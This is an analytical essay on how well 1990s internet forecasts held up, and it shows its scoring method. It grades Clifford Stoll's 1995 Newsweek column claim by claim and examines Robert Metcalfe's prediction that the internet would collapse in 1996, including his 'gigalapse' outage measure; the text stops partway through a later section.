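# How well 1990s internet critics and utopians predicted the network era

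## The internet of the 1990s and how its forecasts can be scored

In the first half of the 1990s the internet turned from a research network into a commercial service that ordinary households could buy, and many writers, engineers and economists published predictions about its effects. Some expected prosperity, freedom and new forms of community. Others expected the network to disappoint, to break down, or to succeed and do harm. Most of the dates they named have now passed, so we can check who was right, about what, and whether the result reflects their reasoning or luck.

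### The network in 1995

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a US military research network that began with four computers in 1969. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds academic research, built NSFNET to give scientists access to its supercomputer centres. NSFNET became the backbone of the American internet, the trunk lines that regional and campus networks connected to. It connected about 2,000 computers in 1986 and more than 2 million by 1993, according to NSF's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*.

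In 1990 Tim Berners-Lee, an engineer at the CERN physics laboratory in Geneva, designed the World Wide Web as a way for scientists to link their documents. Three years later a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a free browser that showed pictures and text on the same page. Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet*, describe Berners-Lee's worry that pictures would clog the limited bandwidth and that people would start using a serious medium for fun, as they later did.

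NSF switched off its backbone on 30 April 1995 and left the traffic to commercial carriers such as MCI and Sprint, though it kept funding a separate research network. Harris and Gerich (1996), in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service*, call the move "a frightening challenge". None of the regional networks met the first deadline, in October 1994, and one or two that had moved to a commercial carrier had to move back temporarily. The final shutdown went smoothly, but it was reasonable in 1995 to wonder whether the new arrangement would hold.

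Households reached the network through a modem on the telephone line. *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995), a national survey of 4,005 people by the Times Mirror Center, counted a modem of 14,400 bits per second as "higher speed". At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph takes a little over nine minutes to arrive. About 14 million Americans went online from home, but only 3% of the public had ever used the Web, and only 8% of online users had bought anything online in the previous month. Of those who went online, 32% said they would miss it "a lot" if it disappeared, while the figure for CD-ROM drives was 40%.

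Worldwide counts are rougher. Pekka Tarjanne then headed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. His *The Internet and the ITU* (1995) put the total at around 27 million users after the growth of 1994. The Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* gives 16 million for 1995. The World Bank series *Internet users for the World*, published in FRED by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives 0.68 users per 100 people for the same year, or about 39 million. The starting point is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

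Current figures for internet use are more reliable than those from the 1990s. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, now use the internet, counting anyone who has gone online in the past three months. Two billion people remain offline. In high-income countries 93% of people are users, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

### Utopians and critics

Rob Kling, who studied the social side of computing at the University of California, Irvine, expected an argument of this kind before most people had heard of the internet. In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, Kling (1990) sorted writing about computers into genres, including utopian writing, in which some technology plays a key part in bringing about a good society, and anti-utopian writing, in which it makes people miserable. He expected utopian writing to dominate the 1990s and studies of how people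 actually used computers to find fewer readers, because such studies "portray a more ambiguous world". But Kaplan (1995) wrote in *More Voices of Doom* that "the voices of doom are, in these days, legion".

*What Are We Doing On-Line?* (Harper's Magazine, 1995) is the edited transcript of an argument among four of the participants. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of a civil liberties group called the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the spread of networked computers "the most transforming technological event since the capture of fire". Kevin Kelly, executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, said language was flourishing online. Sven Birkerts, a literary critic who worked on a typewriter and did not use e-mail, thought the screen would flatten language and pull people away from sustained attention. His book on the subject ended with the words "Refuse it". The writer Mark Slouka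 objected mostly to the word "inevitable", which he thought was used to close a question that should stay open.

The label "utopian" is reasonably clear. It means a forecaster who expected the internet's effects to be large and mostly good. The label "critic" covers three different forecasts, that the internet would disappoint, that it would fail and that it would do harm. A critic who thought the network would collapse and one who thought it would take over the culture could not both be right. Birkerts and Slouka, for example, were afraid that the internet would succeed. The labels also fit some people badly. Barlow said that he did not claim to be creating a utopia and was only "guardedly optimistic".

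### Technology, use and effect

Much of the confusion about who was right comes from lumping together forecasts about different things.

A technology claim is a forecast of what machines or networks will be able to do, and when. New Statesman (2016) quotes one from Berners-Lee, who in 1995 looked forward to the day when a cereal packet would contain a rolled-up colour screen, 1,000 pixels on each side, to stick on the fridge. A use claim is a forecast of what people will do with the technology. For example, Vinton Cerf, one of the engineers behind the internet, said in 1994 that it would have 300 million users by the end of the decade. An effect claim is a forecast of how society, politics or the economy will change as a result. For example, the engineer Bob Smith predicted that by 2015 violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be a permanent part of the cultural landscape.

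Ithiel de Sola Pool, a scholar of communications, made similar distinctions in a 1983 study of old predictions about the telephone, and Book and Frontani applied his scheme to the internet. Pool separated statements about use from statements about social change, and had another category for statements that combined the two. The combined statements are the hardest to score, because a reader who sees that the first half came true tends to accept the second half without checking it.

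The kinds of claim also need different evidence. A technology claim can be checked by looking for the product, and a use claim by counting people. Checking an effect claim requires some idea of how things would have gone without the internet, which nobody has observed. The Internet Society concedes that it is impossible to tell even what would have happened if NSF had kept its backbone running, a much narrower question. Verdicts on effect claims are therefore less certain than the others, and they remain so however much data one collects.

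### Calibration and the Brier score

A good forecaster is often right and is also well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches the share of their forecasts that come true. About nine in ten of the claims they give a 90% chance come true, as do about six in ten of those they give a 60% chance.

The Brier score puts a number on forecasting performance as a whole. Take the gap between the probability given (p) and the outcome (o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all N forecasts:

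Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten claims, and four come true. Each hit leaves a gap of 0.1, which squares to 0.01. Each miss leaves a gap of 0.9, which squares to 0.81. The score is the average of these squares, (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.49. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The confident forecaster did about twice as badly, though the four hits might look impressive if quoted alone.

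A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still score poorly. Had the same forecaster said 40% each time, the calibration would have been perfect, but the score would have been (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. A much lower score requires distinguishing the claims that will come true from those that won't. Giving 90% to the four that came true and 10% to the six that did not would score 0.01.

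Forecasters in the 1990s gave almost no probabilities, which magazines do not usually print. They mostly wrote "will", which Elon University lists, with its derivatives, as the most common cue word in the predictions its researchers collected. Without probabilities, nobody can compute a Brier score, but one can compare the confidence of the wording with the hit rate. A writer who says "will" ten times and is right four times is overconfident on any sensible reading of the word. If the writer is right eight times, overconfidence is much harder to judge, because "will" might mean 80% or 99%. Judgements about calibration in this period are therefore rough, and only large mismatches mean much.

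### Verdicts and safeguards

Since probabilities are missing, each claim gets one of five verdicts:

- **Right:** it happened by the date given, in the sense the forecaster meant.
- **Right but late:** it happened, but clearly after that date.
- **Partly right:** it happened in a weaker form, or only for some people or places.
- **Wrong:** the date has passed and it did not happen.
- **Too vague to score:** nobody could say what would count as a miss.

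The last category is large. Book and Frontani declined to grade any of the predictions they studied, because most were impossible to measure as worded. They quote *Time* magazine's board of economists: "The Internet will transform nearly everything, mostly for good." Undated claims are also hard to score, because they can come true but never quite fail, which makes people who avoid dates look more accurate. Where a writer was plainly talking about the near future, thirty years seems a generous enough time for the claim to have come true. Berners-Lee's cereal packet was more of a wish, so it belongs with the vague predictions.

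The verdicts are fairer when each part of a compound claim is scored separately, so "people will do this, and society will change like that" receives two verdicts.

A forecast has to be scored on its original wording, not the version that later became famous. In the *Harper's* discussion, Birkerts read out a forecast Barlow had published in the *Utne Reader* that within five years everyone reading those words would have an e-mail address, apart from determined Luddites. That claim covers only the readers of one American magazine. Without the clause about readers, it would cover all of humanity and be badly wrong. Even the earliest printed version may not be exact, because reporters and editors can alter what a speaker said, as Elon University warns.

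Finally, each claim needs a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that anyone could have made at the time. For the number of users the trend was public knowledge. Tarjanne told a conference in October 1995 that the internet had doubled in virtually every year of the past decade and looked likely to double again, while making fun of people who extended the curve until users outnumbered human beings. Here is what doubling would have given, next to the World Bank figures from FRED:

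| Year | Users per 100 people | If the 1994 figure had doubled yearly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1995 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1996 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| 1997 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| 1998 | 3.14 | 5.77 |
| 1999 | 4.63 | 11.5 |
| 2000 | 6.72 | 23.1 |

The trend held for two years, and then growth slowed. Growth in internet hosts, meaning computers attached to the network, slowed as well. ITU's *Growing fast* gives 29.6 million hosts in 1998 and 43.2 million in 1999, a rise of 46%. The World Bank shares work out at roughly 280 million users in 1999 and 410 million in 2000, so Cerf's forecast of 300 million was right whichever year one takes as the end of the decade. Continued doubling would have given nearly 700 million users by 1999, and no change would have given about 20 million. Cerf's forecast was much closer than either, so it deserves more credit than a score of "right" alone would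 give it.

Predicting "no change" worked poorly for the Web in particular. The Pew Research Center (1996) found that the share of American online users who had tried the Web rose from 21% in 1995 to 73% in October 1996. Over a short enough period, though, "no change" is often correct, so a critic who predicted only that some habit would survive the year showed little foresight.

### Hindsight and the forecasts people still quote

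Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The evidence that the internet would spread was mixed in the mid-1990s, though it is hard to take doubters seriously now that 6.3 billion people are online. Tarjanne pointed out that the internet had gained 14 million users in 1994, fewer than cable television (15 million), mobile phones (19 million) or ordinary telephone lines (38 million). The Times Mirror Center found more than 8 million American households with a modem that nobody used. Based on that survey, a sensible person in 1995 might have expected the CD-ROM to succeed instead. Hindsight bias can also favour critics, because a vague warning from 1995 can look precise once a harm has appeared. The only remedy is to judge each forecast by what the forecaster could have known at the time.

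The forecasts still in circulation are also a biased sample. People repeat predictions that are funny or uncannily accurate. The New Statesman list collects the funny kind and invites readers to look up more "weird and wonderful" examples. A sober numerical forecast that turned out about right, like Cerf's, is less likely to be repeated. The predictions published at the time were skewed too, since people with a stake in the technology made the overwhelming majority of those that Book and Frontani collected from the press.

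The hit rate among famous forecasts does not measure how well people in the 1990s forecast in general. They are still useful for comparing how people reasoned, because the forecasters usually argued at length and readers can see where the arguments went wrong. Estimating the general hit rate would require a collection that nobody picked for entertainment, such as the roughly 4,000 predictions that Elon University gathered but did not grade.

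## Clifford Stoll, 1995: the internet will not replace shops, newspapers or teachers

By 1995 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer from Berkeley, had been using computer networks for two decades. He took part in the 1986 investigation that caught the hacker Markus Hess (Techaeris, 2021). On 27 February 1995 *Newsweek* printed his column "The Internet? Bah!", also known as "Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana". His book *Silicon Snake Oil*, which makes the same case in more detail, came out within weeks.

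The column, which The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints in full, opens with visionaries' promises that people would work from home, classrooms would go multimedia, shopping would move from malls to modems, and networks would make government more democratic. Stoll answered "Baloney" and then went through most of the promises one at a time, which makes his predictions unusually easy to check.

Stoll did not write in the column that the internet would fail. The Hustle's introduction says he predicted that it would die after 1996 and that hardware and software would "top out in the mid-90s", but neither claim is in the column. He came closest in a radio interview the same year, partly transcribed in MPR News' *The Internet will be a fad, claimed scientist in '95*. He said that within two or three years people would shrug the internet off as "a fad of the early 90's", though they might still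 collect their e-mail. He was wrong, as the share of the world's population online more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, according to World Bank figures.

### The column's claims

| Claim | Kind | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People will not soon buy books and newspapers over the internet | Use | Amazon opened within months | Wrong |
| Online shopping will not catch on without salespeople | Use | It became a large minority of retail | Wrong |
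| Stores will not become obsolete | Use | Most retail spending is still offline | Right |
| The internet lacks a trustworthy way to send money | Technology | Shoppers now pay online routinely | Wrong |
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Use | Print readership collapsed | Wrong |
| Telecommuting is a fantasy | Use | Many people work from home, but offices survive | Partly right |
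| No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher | Technology | Schools still depend on teachers | Right |
| No computer network will change the way government works | Effect | Depends on what counts as a change | Too vague to score |
| The internet is a wasteland of unfiltered data | Technology | Finding things became easy, but judging them did not | Partly right |
| When everyone can post, harassment and shouting follow | Use | Both persisted | Right |
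| Online chat is a limp substitute for meeting friends | Effect | No outcome could settle it | Too vague to score |

Of the nine Stoll claims with a usable verdict, three were right, two partly right and four wrong. This is a poor record given how confidently he made them, introducing several with "The truth is".

Every scorable claim in Stoll's column is a version of "no change". Shops, newspapers, offices and teachers would carry on, and the network would stay as slow, untrustworthy and rude as it was in early 1995. His forecasts could therefore hardly beat a baseline that also predicts no change. That prediction held for some of these things and failed for others, and his reasons help explain which.

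### Shops and payment

Stoll's evidence against online shopping was that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire internet handled in a month. This may well have been true, but it compared their sizes in 1995, while the forecasts he was mocking were about growth.

Amazon started selling books later in 1995, and Alaska Airlines had begun selling tickets online by the end of the year, according to The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017). Stoll was therefore wrong to dispute the forecast by Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab, that people would "soon" buy books over the network.

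Shopping in general took much longer to move online. The Census Bureau's measure, in FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, starts at 0.6% of US retail sales in the last quarter of 1999 and reached 1.0% a year later, so Stoll's column still looked fairly accurate in 2000. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 17.1%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts it at nearly 18% for the third quarter, with online sales up 10.4% over the year and all retail sales up 5.6%. But Americans still spend more than 82 cents of each retail dollar offline, so Stoll was right to laugh at the idea that stores would become obsolete.

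Stoll thought the network lacked "a most essential ingredient of capitalism: salespeople". Elhefnawy (2022), in *A Generation On*, replies that people buying cornflakes and underwear care far more about convenience and price than about human contact, and that many would go to some trouble to avoid a pushy salesperson or a long checkout line.

The column's remarks on payment described conditions in 1995 and were defensible, since the Times Mirror survey showed that few people were buying anything online yet. Stoll went further elsewhere that year, claiming in a statement collected in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll* that no authentication software could make buyers as trusting as they are when they meet the seller in person. Americans spent $347.3 billion online in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows*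 (2026). This shows only that buyers trust the system enough to use it, not that online fraud is rare.

### Newspapers

Stoll's claim about newspapers looked right for about ten years. Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) puts US weekday circulation at 58.2 million in 1995 and 53.3 million in 2005, a fall of only 8%. Advertising revenue peaked at $49.4 billion in 2005. By 2022, circulation had fallen to 20.9 million, print and digital combined, and advertising revenue to $9.8 billion.

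Newspaper circulation began falling before the Web, after a peak in 1984. If the average yearly loss of 1990–95 had continued, circulation would have been about 36 million in 2022. The recorded figure is far lower, but it leaves out many digital subscribers to the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Adding their subscriptions to the audited figures brings the total to about 43 million, though Pew cautions that the two kinds of count cannot be added together exactly.

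That correction is good news for two newspapers, but it doesn't support Stoll's prediction, because these subscribers read on screens. Another of his statements in the Elon University collection was that "a computer-screen newspaper will never take the place of a real one".

More recent numbers are worse. The annual survey by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school put daily circulation at just over 15 million, according to Fortune (2025). Poynter's report on the same survey says that fewer than 1,000 dailies remain and that more than 80% of them print fewer than seven days a week. *US newspaper circulations 2026* (Brooker, 2026) found that only one of the 50 largest audited papers increased its print circulation year over year in the six months to March 2026.

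Stoll wrote that nothing online would *replace* the newspaper, and in many places that is true in a sense he probably didn't intend, because newspapers have closed and nothing has taken their place. Nearly three American newspapers closed per week over the past year, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2026) counts 238 counties with no professional local news source, 26 more than a year earlier. But Stoll plainly expected newspapers to keep their readers, so the verdict on his prediction is still "wrong".

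### Teachers, offices, government and noise

Stoll's claim about teachers held up. He argued that readers would remember two or three great teachers but no educational filmstrips, and that classroom computers were expensive and required a lot of teacher training.

Stoll claimed that CD-ROMs would not replace teachers, and he was clearly right, though that doesn't settle whether any software could ever do a teacher's job. The pandemic school closures of 2020 tested something slightly different, because most of the children on video calls still had a teacher but had lost the classroom. Many fell behind, which fits Stoll's broader view that teaching depends on people being together, but illness and upheaval at home make it hard to attribute this to remote teaching alone.

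Later assessments of Stoll's column disagree about telecommuting. *Newsweek* revisited the column in 2017 and wrote of telecommuting, "This fully happened", according to The 1995 Blog. Five years later, Elhefnawy counted it among the things Stoll was right to doubt, citing employers' continued hostility to it. The two seem to be judging different claims. Stoll more fully argued that people working from home would not replace offices, and that the arrangement might suit jobs like data entry or telephone sales. Offices survived, but home working spread well beyond those jobs.

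Stoll's evidence about government was a single campaign. Andy Spano, a candidate for county executive in Westchester County, New York, put every press release and position paper on a bulletin board, and fewer than 30 voters logged in. It's hard to know what would count as changing "the way government works", so von Gehlen and Elhefnawy could both be right. Von Gehlen cites Barack Obama's web campaigns as evidence against Stoll in *Warum das Internet scheitern wird*, while Elhefnawy thinks the network never brought a radical advance for democracy and has helped authorities at least as much as dissenters.

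Stoll's passage on Usenet, a worldwide bulletin board where anyone could post, has aged best. He compared it to citizens band radio, "complete with handles, harassment, and anonymous threats", and added, "When most everyone shouts, few listen." Jeff Balke, in the Houston Press, calls this perhaps the most incisive part of the column. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018), on The 1995 Blog, replies that the passage mainly shows how loud the internet already was. Both readings seem fair, because Stoll was describing the present but deserves credit for implying that it would last.

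Search engines resolved only part of his related complaint about unfiltered data. They solved the problem of finding a document, but a reader still has to work out whether to believe it.

Nobody can score Stoll's claim that online chat is a "limp substitute" for coffee with friends. The column also says that networks isolate people. This is a claim about the internet's effects, and judging it requires the research on loneliness that a later section covers.

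### The argument from present defects

Much of the column relies on one pattern of reasoning:

1. The service does this job badly today.
2. The faults belong to the medium, and not just to the current version of it.
3. So the promise that it will do the job well is false.

Step 1 was mostly true, and Stoll knew the network better than nearly all of his readers. His conclusion depends on step 2, which he hardly argues for.

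Stoll's best example was his own Web search for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar. Hundreds of files came up, and he spent 15 minutes sorting through them. One was a biography by an eighth grader, another was a computer game that didn't work, and a third was a picture of a London monument. None had the answer, and messages telling him to try again later because of "too many connections" kept interrupting the search.

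In those 15 minutes, the results came in no useful order, nothing on the screen separated good files from bad ones, and the servers were too busy. Stoll treated these problems as inherent to the internet. But ranking and server capacity were engineering problems, and anyone who solved them could expect a very large number of customers. AltaVista, a much better search engine, launched before the end of the year. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who later founded Google, also met in 1995, according to The 1995 Blog's *'The Internet? Bah!'* (2015). A search now returns the date, 21 October 1805, almost at once.

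Stoll foresaw the general shape of the solution to the filtering problem, though it would be unfair to expect him to have foreseen Google. In another 1995 statement in the Elon University collection, he predicted that within ten years somebody would work out how to charge for information online, and that the money at stake would make good material easier to separate from bad. If money could fix the problem within a decade, then the "wasteland" was temporary, and Stoll should not have used it in his column as a reason to dismiss the internet.

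A defect that many people will pay to remove is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit. But the defect may not go away soon, because demand gets people working on a problem and some problems are much harder than others. Elhefnawy points out that the press of the mid-1990s widely presented virtual reality as imminent, and that people in 2022 were still talking vaguely about the "Metaverse". School administrators wanted computers "desperately", according to Stoll, but the CD-ROM still didn't replace the teacher.

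The Usenet passage holds up better because it traces the fault to the feature that people liked. Stoll wrote that every voice could be heard cheaply and instantly, and that as a result every voice *was* heard. Faster modems would not fix this. Fixing it means making posting harder or paying someone to moderate, and both take away some of the appeal. The passage therefore gives a reason to expect the problem to persist, which most of the column's other complaints do not.

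Stoll's reasoning from present defects could also make him too optimistic. In *Silicon Snake Oil*, as The 1995 Blog quotes it, he suspected that Big Brother would have trouble tracing people, because "simple obscurity and the high cost of uncovering information" would protect their privacy. The cost was high in 1995, but that was a defect for anyone who wanted the data, and they had every reason to pay to fix it. The same book expected video on demand to "remain a dream" and doubted that the telephone would merge with the computer. Treating 1995's costs and capacities as fixed explains all three mistakes. A general dislike of computers would explain the ones about video and phones, but not the one about privacy, where he missed a harm that critics now take very seriously.

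Business Insider attributes Stoll's error to a failure to imagine that the technology would improve. Wondermark's *True Stuff* suggests that he was too close to the network and could only see the structure he already knew.

Elhefnawy disagrees, arguing that Stoll made surprisingly little of the technical limits of 1995 and based his case on the need for human contact. This fairly describes the passages on salespeople, teachers and friends. It also helps to explain Stoll's mixed record, because he tended to be right about activities that centre on human contact, such as teaching, but contact is a small part of what most people want from a shop. However, the Trafalgar search, the unreadable screen and the missing payment system are arguments from the technology's defects at the time, and he needed them to dismiss online publishing and shopping as thoroughly as he did.

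### The admission and the defenders

In 2010 the column resurfaced on the website Boing Boing, and Stoll responded in the comments. "Wrong? Yep," he wrote, adding that few of his many mistakes had been as public. He said he had been trying to counter the many claims that the internet would solve everyone's problems, and that now, whenever he thinks he knows what's happening, he reminds himself that he might be wrong.

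Stoll's defenders mostly defend only the claim in his headline, that the Web won't be nirvana. A 2021 Techaeris editorial declared in its title that Stoll was right and the Web isn't nirvana. Elhefnawy argues more carefully that people might now remember Stoll as more clear-sighted than his contemporaries if he had claimed only that, or had added that some of the promised changes might take a very long time. Instead, he dismissed nearly everything, apparently over any time frame that mattered to his readers.

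PJ Media's *When Newsweek Violated Arthur C. Clarke's First Law* (2015) asks whether anybody thought the Web *would* be nirvana. Hardly anyone said so outright, and even Barlow stopped short of it. Stoll's headline claim that the Web would not be nirvana is therefore true, but it was so safe that he deserves very little credit for it as a forecaster. His specific predictions about books, shops and newspapers were riskier, and he got them wrong.

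The same PJ Media article also credits Stoll with foreseeing the internet's mob behaviour and its damage to retail business. His column does describe the mob behaviour, but his point about the mall was that shops had nothing to worry about.

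## Robert Metcalfe, 1995: the internet will collapse within a year

In 1973, Robert Metcalfe developed Ethernet at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It is still the usual way to wire together the computers in a building. He founded the networking company 3Com in 1979, and by 1995 he was writing a column for *InfoWorld*, a trade magazine. In his 4 December column, he predicted that the internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University.

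He was wrong. The network kept running through 1996, and the share of the world's population using it almost doubled.

In *Do the numbers add up to an intoxicated Internet facing a hangover?*, Metcalfe (1996) repeated the forecast but described himself as optimistic about the long run. He told the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1997) in an interview that a series of collapses would discredit the people running the network and lead to an "industrial-strength Internet", which he thought would have unlimited potential.

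### Ten reasons

The column gave ten reasons for expecting a collapse. In April 1997 Kent England, a network consultant in California, graded all ten on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), a forum for the engineers who ran the internet's main networks. His grades appear below, next to verdicts made with three decades of hindsight.

| Reason | Forecast for 1996 | England's grade, 1997 | Verdict now |
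| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Investors notice their losses and stop paying | Credit | Right but late |
| Digital money | Without cheap, tiny payments there is little online commerce | Credit | Wrong |
| Measurement | Advertisers stay away and users go back to television | Credit | Wrong |
| Monopolies | Local phone companies neglect fast access, which chokes the Web | Credit | Partly right |
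| Security | Break-ins drive businesses behind firewalls and out of reach | No credit | Wrong |
| Compatibility | A war over standards tears the Web | No credit | Wrong |
| Capacity | The network overloads and cannot pay for new lines | Partial credit | Wrong |
| Privacy | Publicised violations turn a backlash into a collapse | No credit | Wrong |
| Video | The network fails to deliver video and stops growing without it | No credit | Wrong |
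| Pornography | Arguments about pornography bury the pornography itself | No credit | Too vague to score |

The last reason was a joke, as was the ending, in which CD-ROMs sent by Federal Express became the information superhighway. But Metcalfe kept defending the main forecast for more than a year, so it seems right to treat the rest as sincere.

England's total was four out of ten, excluding partial credit. Two of those four look plainly wrong today. On digital money, Metcalfe argued that each transaction cost at least 50 cents and that commerce would stay small until somebody fixed this. England thought this was "largely true", though he wondered whether Amazon proved anything. Metcalfe's premise was reasonable, and payments of a few cents never became a common way to buy things on the Web. But his conclusion didn't follow, because shoppers used credit cards to buy more expensive things.

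England's decision to credit Metcalfe for the measurement claim is odder, because England wrote in the same entry that the claim didn't seem to be true. Metcalfe expected advertisers to avoid a medium whose audience could not be counted. Facebook earned $28.3 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2021, according to its *Announces New Financial Reporting Segment Structure Beginning in Fourth Quarter 2021* (2021).

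Metcalfe's prediction of financial losses was early. He wrote that everyone would see the losses in January 1996 and that the search for "greater fools" to absorb them would fail. England gave him credit because most internet stocks had fallen to more reasonable prices by 1997. They then climbed again until 2000, when investors did run out of greater fools. Of the four claims, the one about phone companies has proved the most accurate. Most homes waited years for a fast connection, although the delay did not make the Web collapse.

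England also made a bad forecast. He did not expect the well-publicised privacy violations that Metcalfe had predicted, but they happened, and people stayed online.

On compatibility, Metcalfe relied on a rule that carries his name. Metcalfe's law holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users, because n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten users make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Elon University quotes him applying the "inverse" of the law: if half the users retreat into private company networks, the internet loses about three quarters of its value, not half. The arithmetic is fine, but it gives no reason to expect people to leave in the first place. With users doubling, as they nearly did in 1996, the same law implies that the network becomes about four times as valuable and attracts still more people. (Paul Krugman attacked the law from another direction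 in 1998.)

Some of Metcalfe's reasons also conflict. If most users went back to television, the lines would not overload. He joked about this himself, writing that the internet could not pay for continued growth but that there wouldn't be any, "so no problem".

### The capacity argument

Limited capacity was the most serious of Metcalfe's reasons, and he kept returning to it. The network had already become overloaded when the O.J. Simpson verdict sent people online, and he thought its basic protocols handled overload badly, as Elon University quotes him. His deeper objection was to flat pricing. In 1997 a dial-up connection cost about $20 a month whether the customer used it for one hour a week or 160, according to Garfinkel. That works out at roughly $4.60 an hour for the light user and 3 cents for the heavy one.

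An extra hour therefore costs the user nothing, and use grows until the lines are full. The provider earns nothing from that hour either, so it has no new money for more lines and a reason to want customers to stay offline. As spare capacity disappears, a small accident can cause wider failures. If a digger cuts a cable, the traffic moves to other lines that are already full, and these fail too. Metcalfe wanted to charge by use, with a price on every web address, and compared the internet to the old shared computers that were "forever bogging down" for the same reason.

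A little algebra shows where the argument is weak. Suppose each subscriber pays a monthly fee f and generates u units of traffic, and each unit costs the provider c to carry. The provider covers its costs as long as

u × c ≤ f

The number of subscribers cancels out, so adding customers does not by itself hurt the provider. If f and c stay fixed while u keeps rising, the provider eventually gets into financial trouble, as Metcalfe said. But if c halves each time u doubles, the same fee continues to cover the cost. This is closer to what happened. Many homes still pay a flat monthly price, and a connection of 100 million bits per second is about 7,000 times faster than the 14,400-bit-per-second modem of 1995.

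Somebody had to pay for the new lines before the fees came in, and Metcalfe expected investors to leave in 1996. Instead they stayed and financed an enormous amount of new cable, so his error about money made his error about capacity worse. By 2001 the industry had far more fibre than it could sell. Many of those investors lost their money, which counts in Metcalfe's favour, but the lines remained.

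Metcalfe did have evidence. In June 1996 Netcom, a large American provider, lost service for 13 hours. In *InfoWorld Column on Netcom-Cisco Ampersand Collapse*, Metcalfe (1996) reported with some satisfaction that Netcom's chief executive had told the *Boston Globe* that internet companies faced "ruthless competition" and lacked the billions needed for reliability upgrades.

### From kilolapse to gigalapse

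The original column never defined "collapse", as England pointed out. Metcalfe defined it seven months later, after the Netcom failure. American telephone companies had to report any outage that cut off more than 50,000 people for more than an hour, and he proposed calling an internet outage of that size a collapse, or a "50 kilolapse". One lapse is one person cut off for one hour. Netcom had 400,000 customers, and its outage came to 5.2 million user-hours, or 5.2 megalapses. Metcalfe added that there might "eventually" be some gigalapses, or outages of a billion user-hours each.

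Per Gregers Bilse, who managed network operations at a European provider, was unimpressed. In *My InfoWorld Column About NANOG*, Bilse (1996) wrote that estimates put the internet at about 60 million users, so Netcom's customers were some 0.67% of the total. He thought 60 million was inflated, but halving it only raised the share to 1.3%.

The largest outage Metcalfe found in 1996 was at America Online (AOL) in August, which he put at 118 megalapses. That matches the Deseret News report *Outage leaves America offline for 19 long hours*, in which 6.3 million customers lost service for 18 hours and 45 minutes, or about 118 million customer-hours. He must have counted every subscriber for the whole outage, even while they were asleep. Even by this generous count, the outage was less than an eighth of a gigalapse. With Bilse's figure of 60 million users, a gigalapse in 1996 would have required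 the entire internet to be down for nearly 17 hours.

### Eating the column

In 1995 Metcalfe promised a conference of Web engineers in Boston that he would eat the column if he was wrong. In April 1997 he told InfoWorld readers that he would use a speech at that year's conference, in Santa Clara, to argue that he shouldn't have to. Reuters' *Sage who warned of Net's collapse eats his words* (1997) reports that Metcalfe listed the year's outages and called a voice vote, and the crowd chanted "Eat, baby, Eat!" When he offered to eat a cake decorated to look like the column, they booed. He then tore up the page, blended it with some liquid, and ate the pulp from a bowl.

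Metcalfe conceded less than eating his column suggests. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told the NANOG engineers that he had eaten it only because no gigalapse had occurred in 1996. He said "we were lucky", repeated that providers needed to cooperate more, and wrote, "I stand by my story." He later told the South China Morning Post, in *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*, that he had predicted the internet would "slow down and break down occasionally". That is a much safer claim than catastrophic collapse, and it would hardly have been a forecast, since Metcalfe (1996) had already heard from a former backbone engineer, Vadim Antonov, that such breakdowns had happened many times.

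Still, Metcalfe deserves credit for an honesty rare among forecasters of the period. He named a year and a penalty for being wrong, so it was clear in 1997 that the forecast had expired. He could also have claimed he was right under the definition he gave in July 1996, because the Netcom outage was about a hundred times larger than the 50 kilolapses it required. Instead he conceded, using a threshold 20,000 times higher than that definition, though pressure from a thousand people shouting at him may have contributed.

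The penalty was probably not much of a deterrent. According to The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015), in 2015 Metcalfe called it the "Best publicity stunt I ever did" and thought the failed forecast had perhaps made him better known than Ethernet had.

### Have there been gigalapses since?

England expected a gigalapse eventually but warned Metcalfe not to claim it as a success. He wrote that only the "unending scaling of the Net" would make the prediction come true. Jerry Scharf, another engineer on the list, similarly told Metcalfe that the metric would be met "without your logic being validated".

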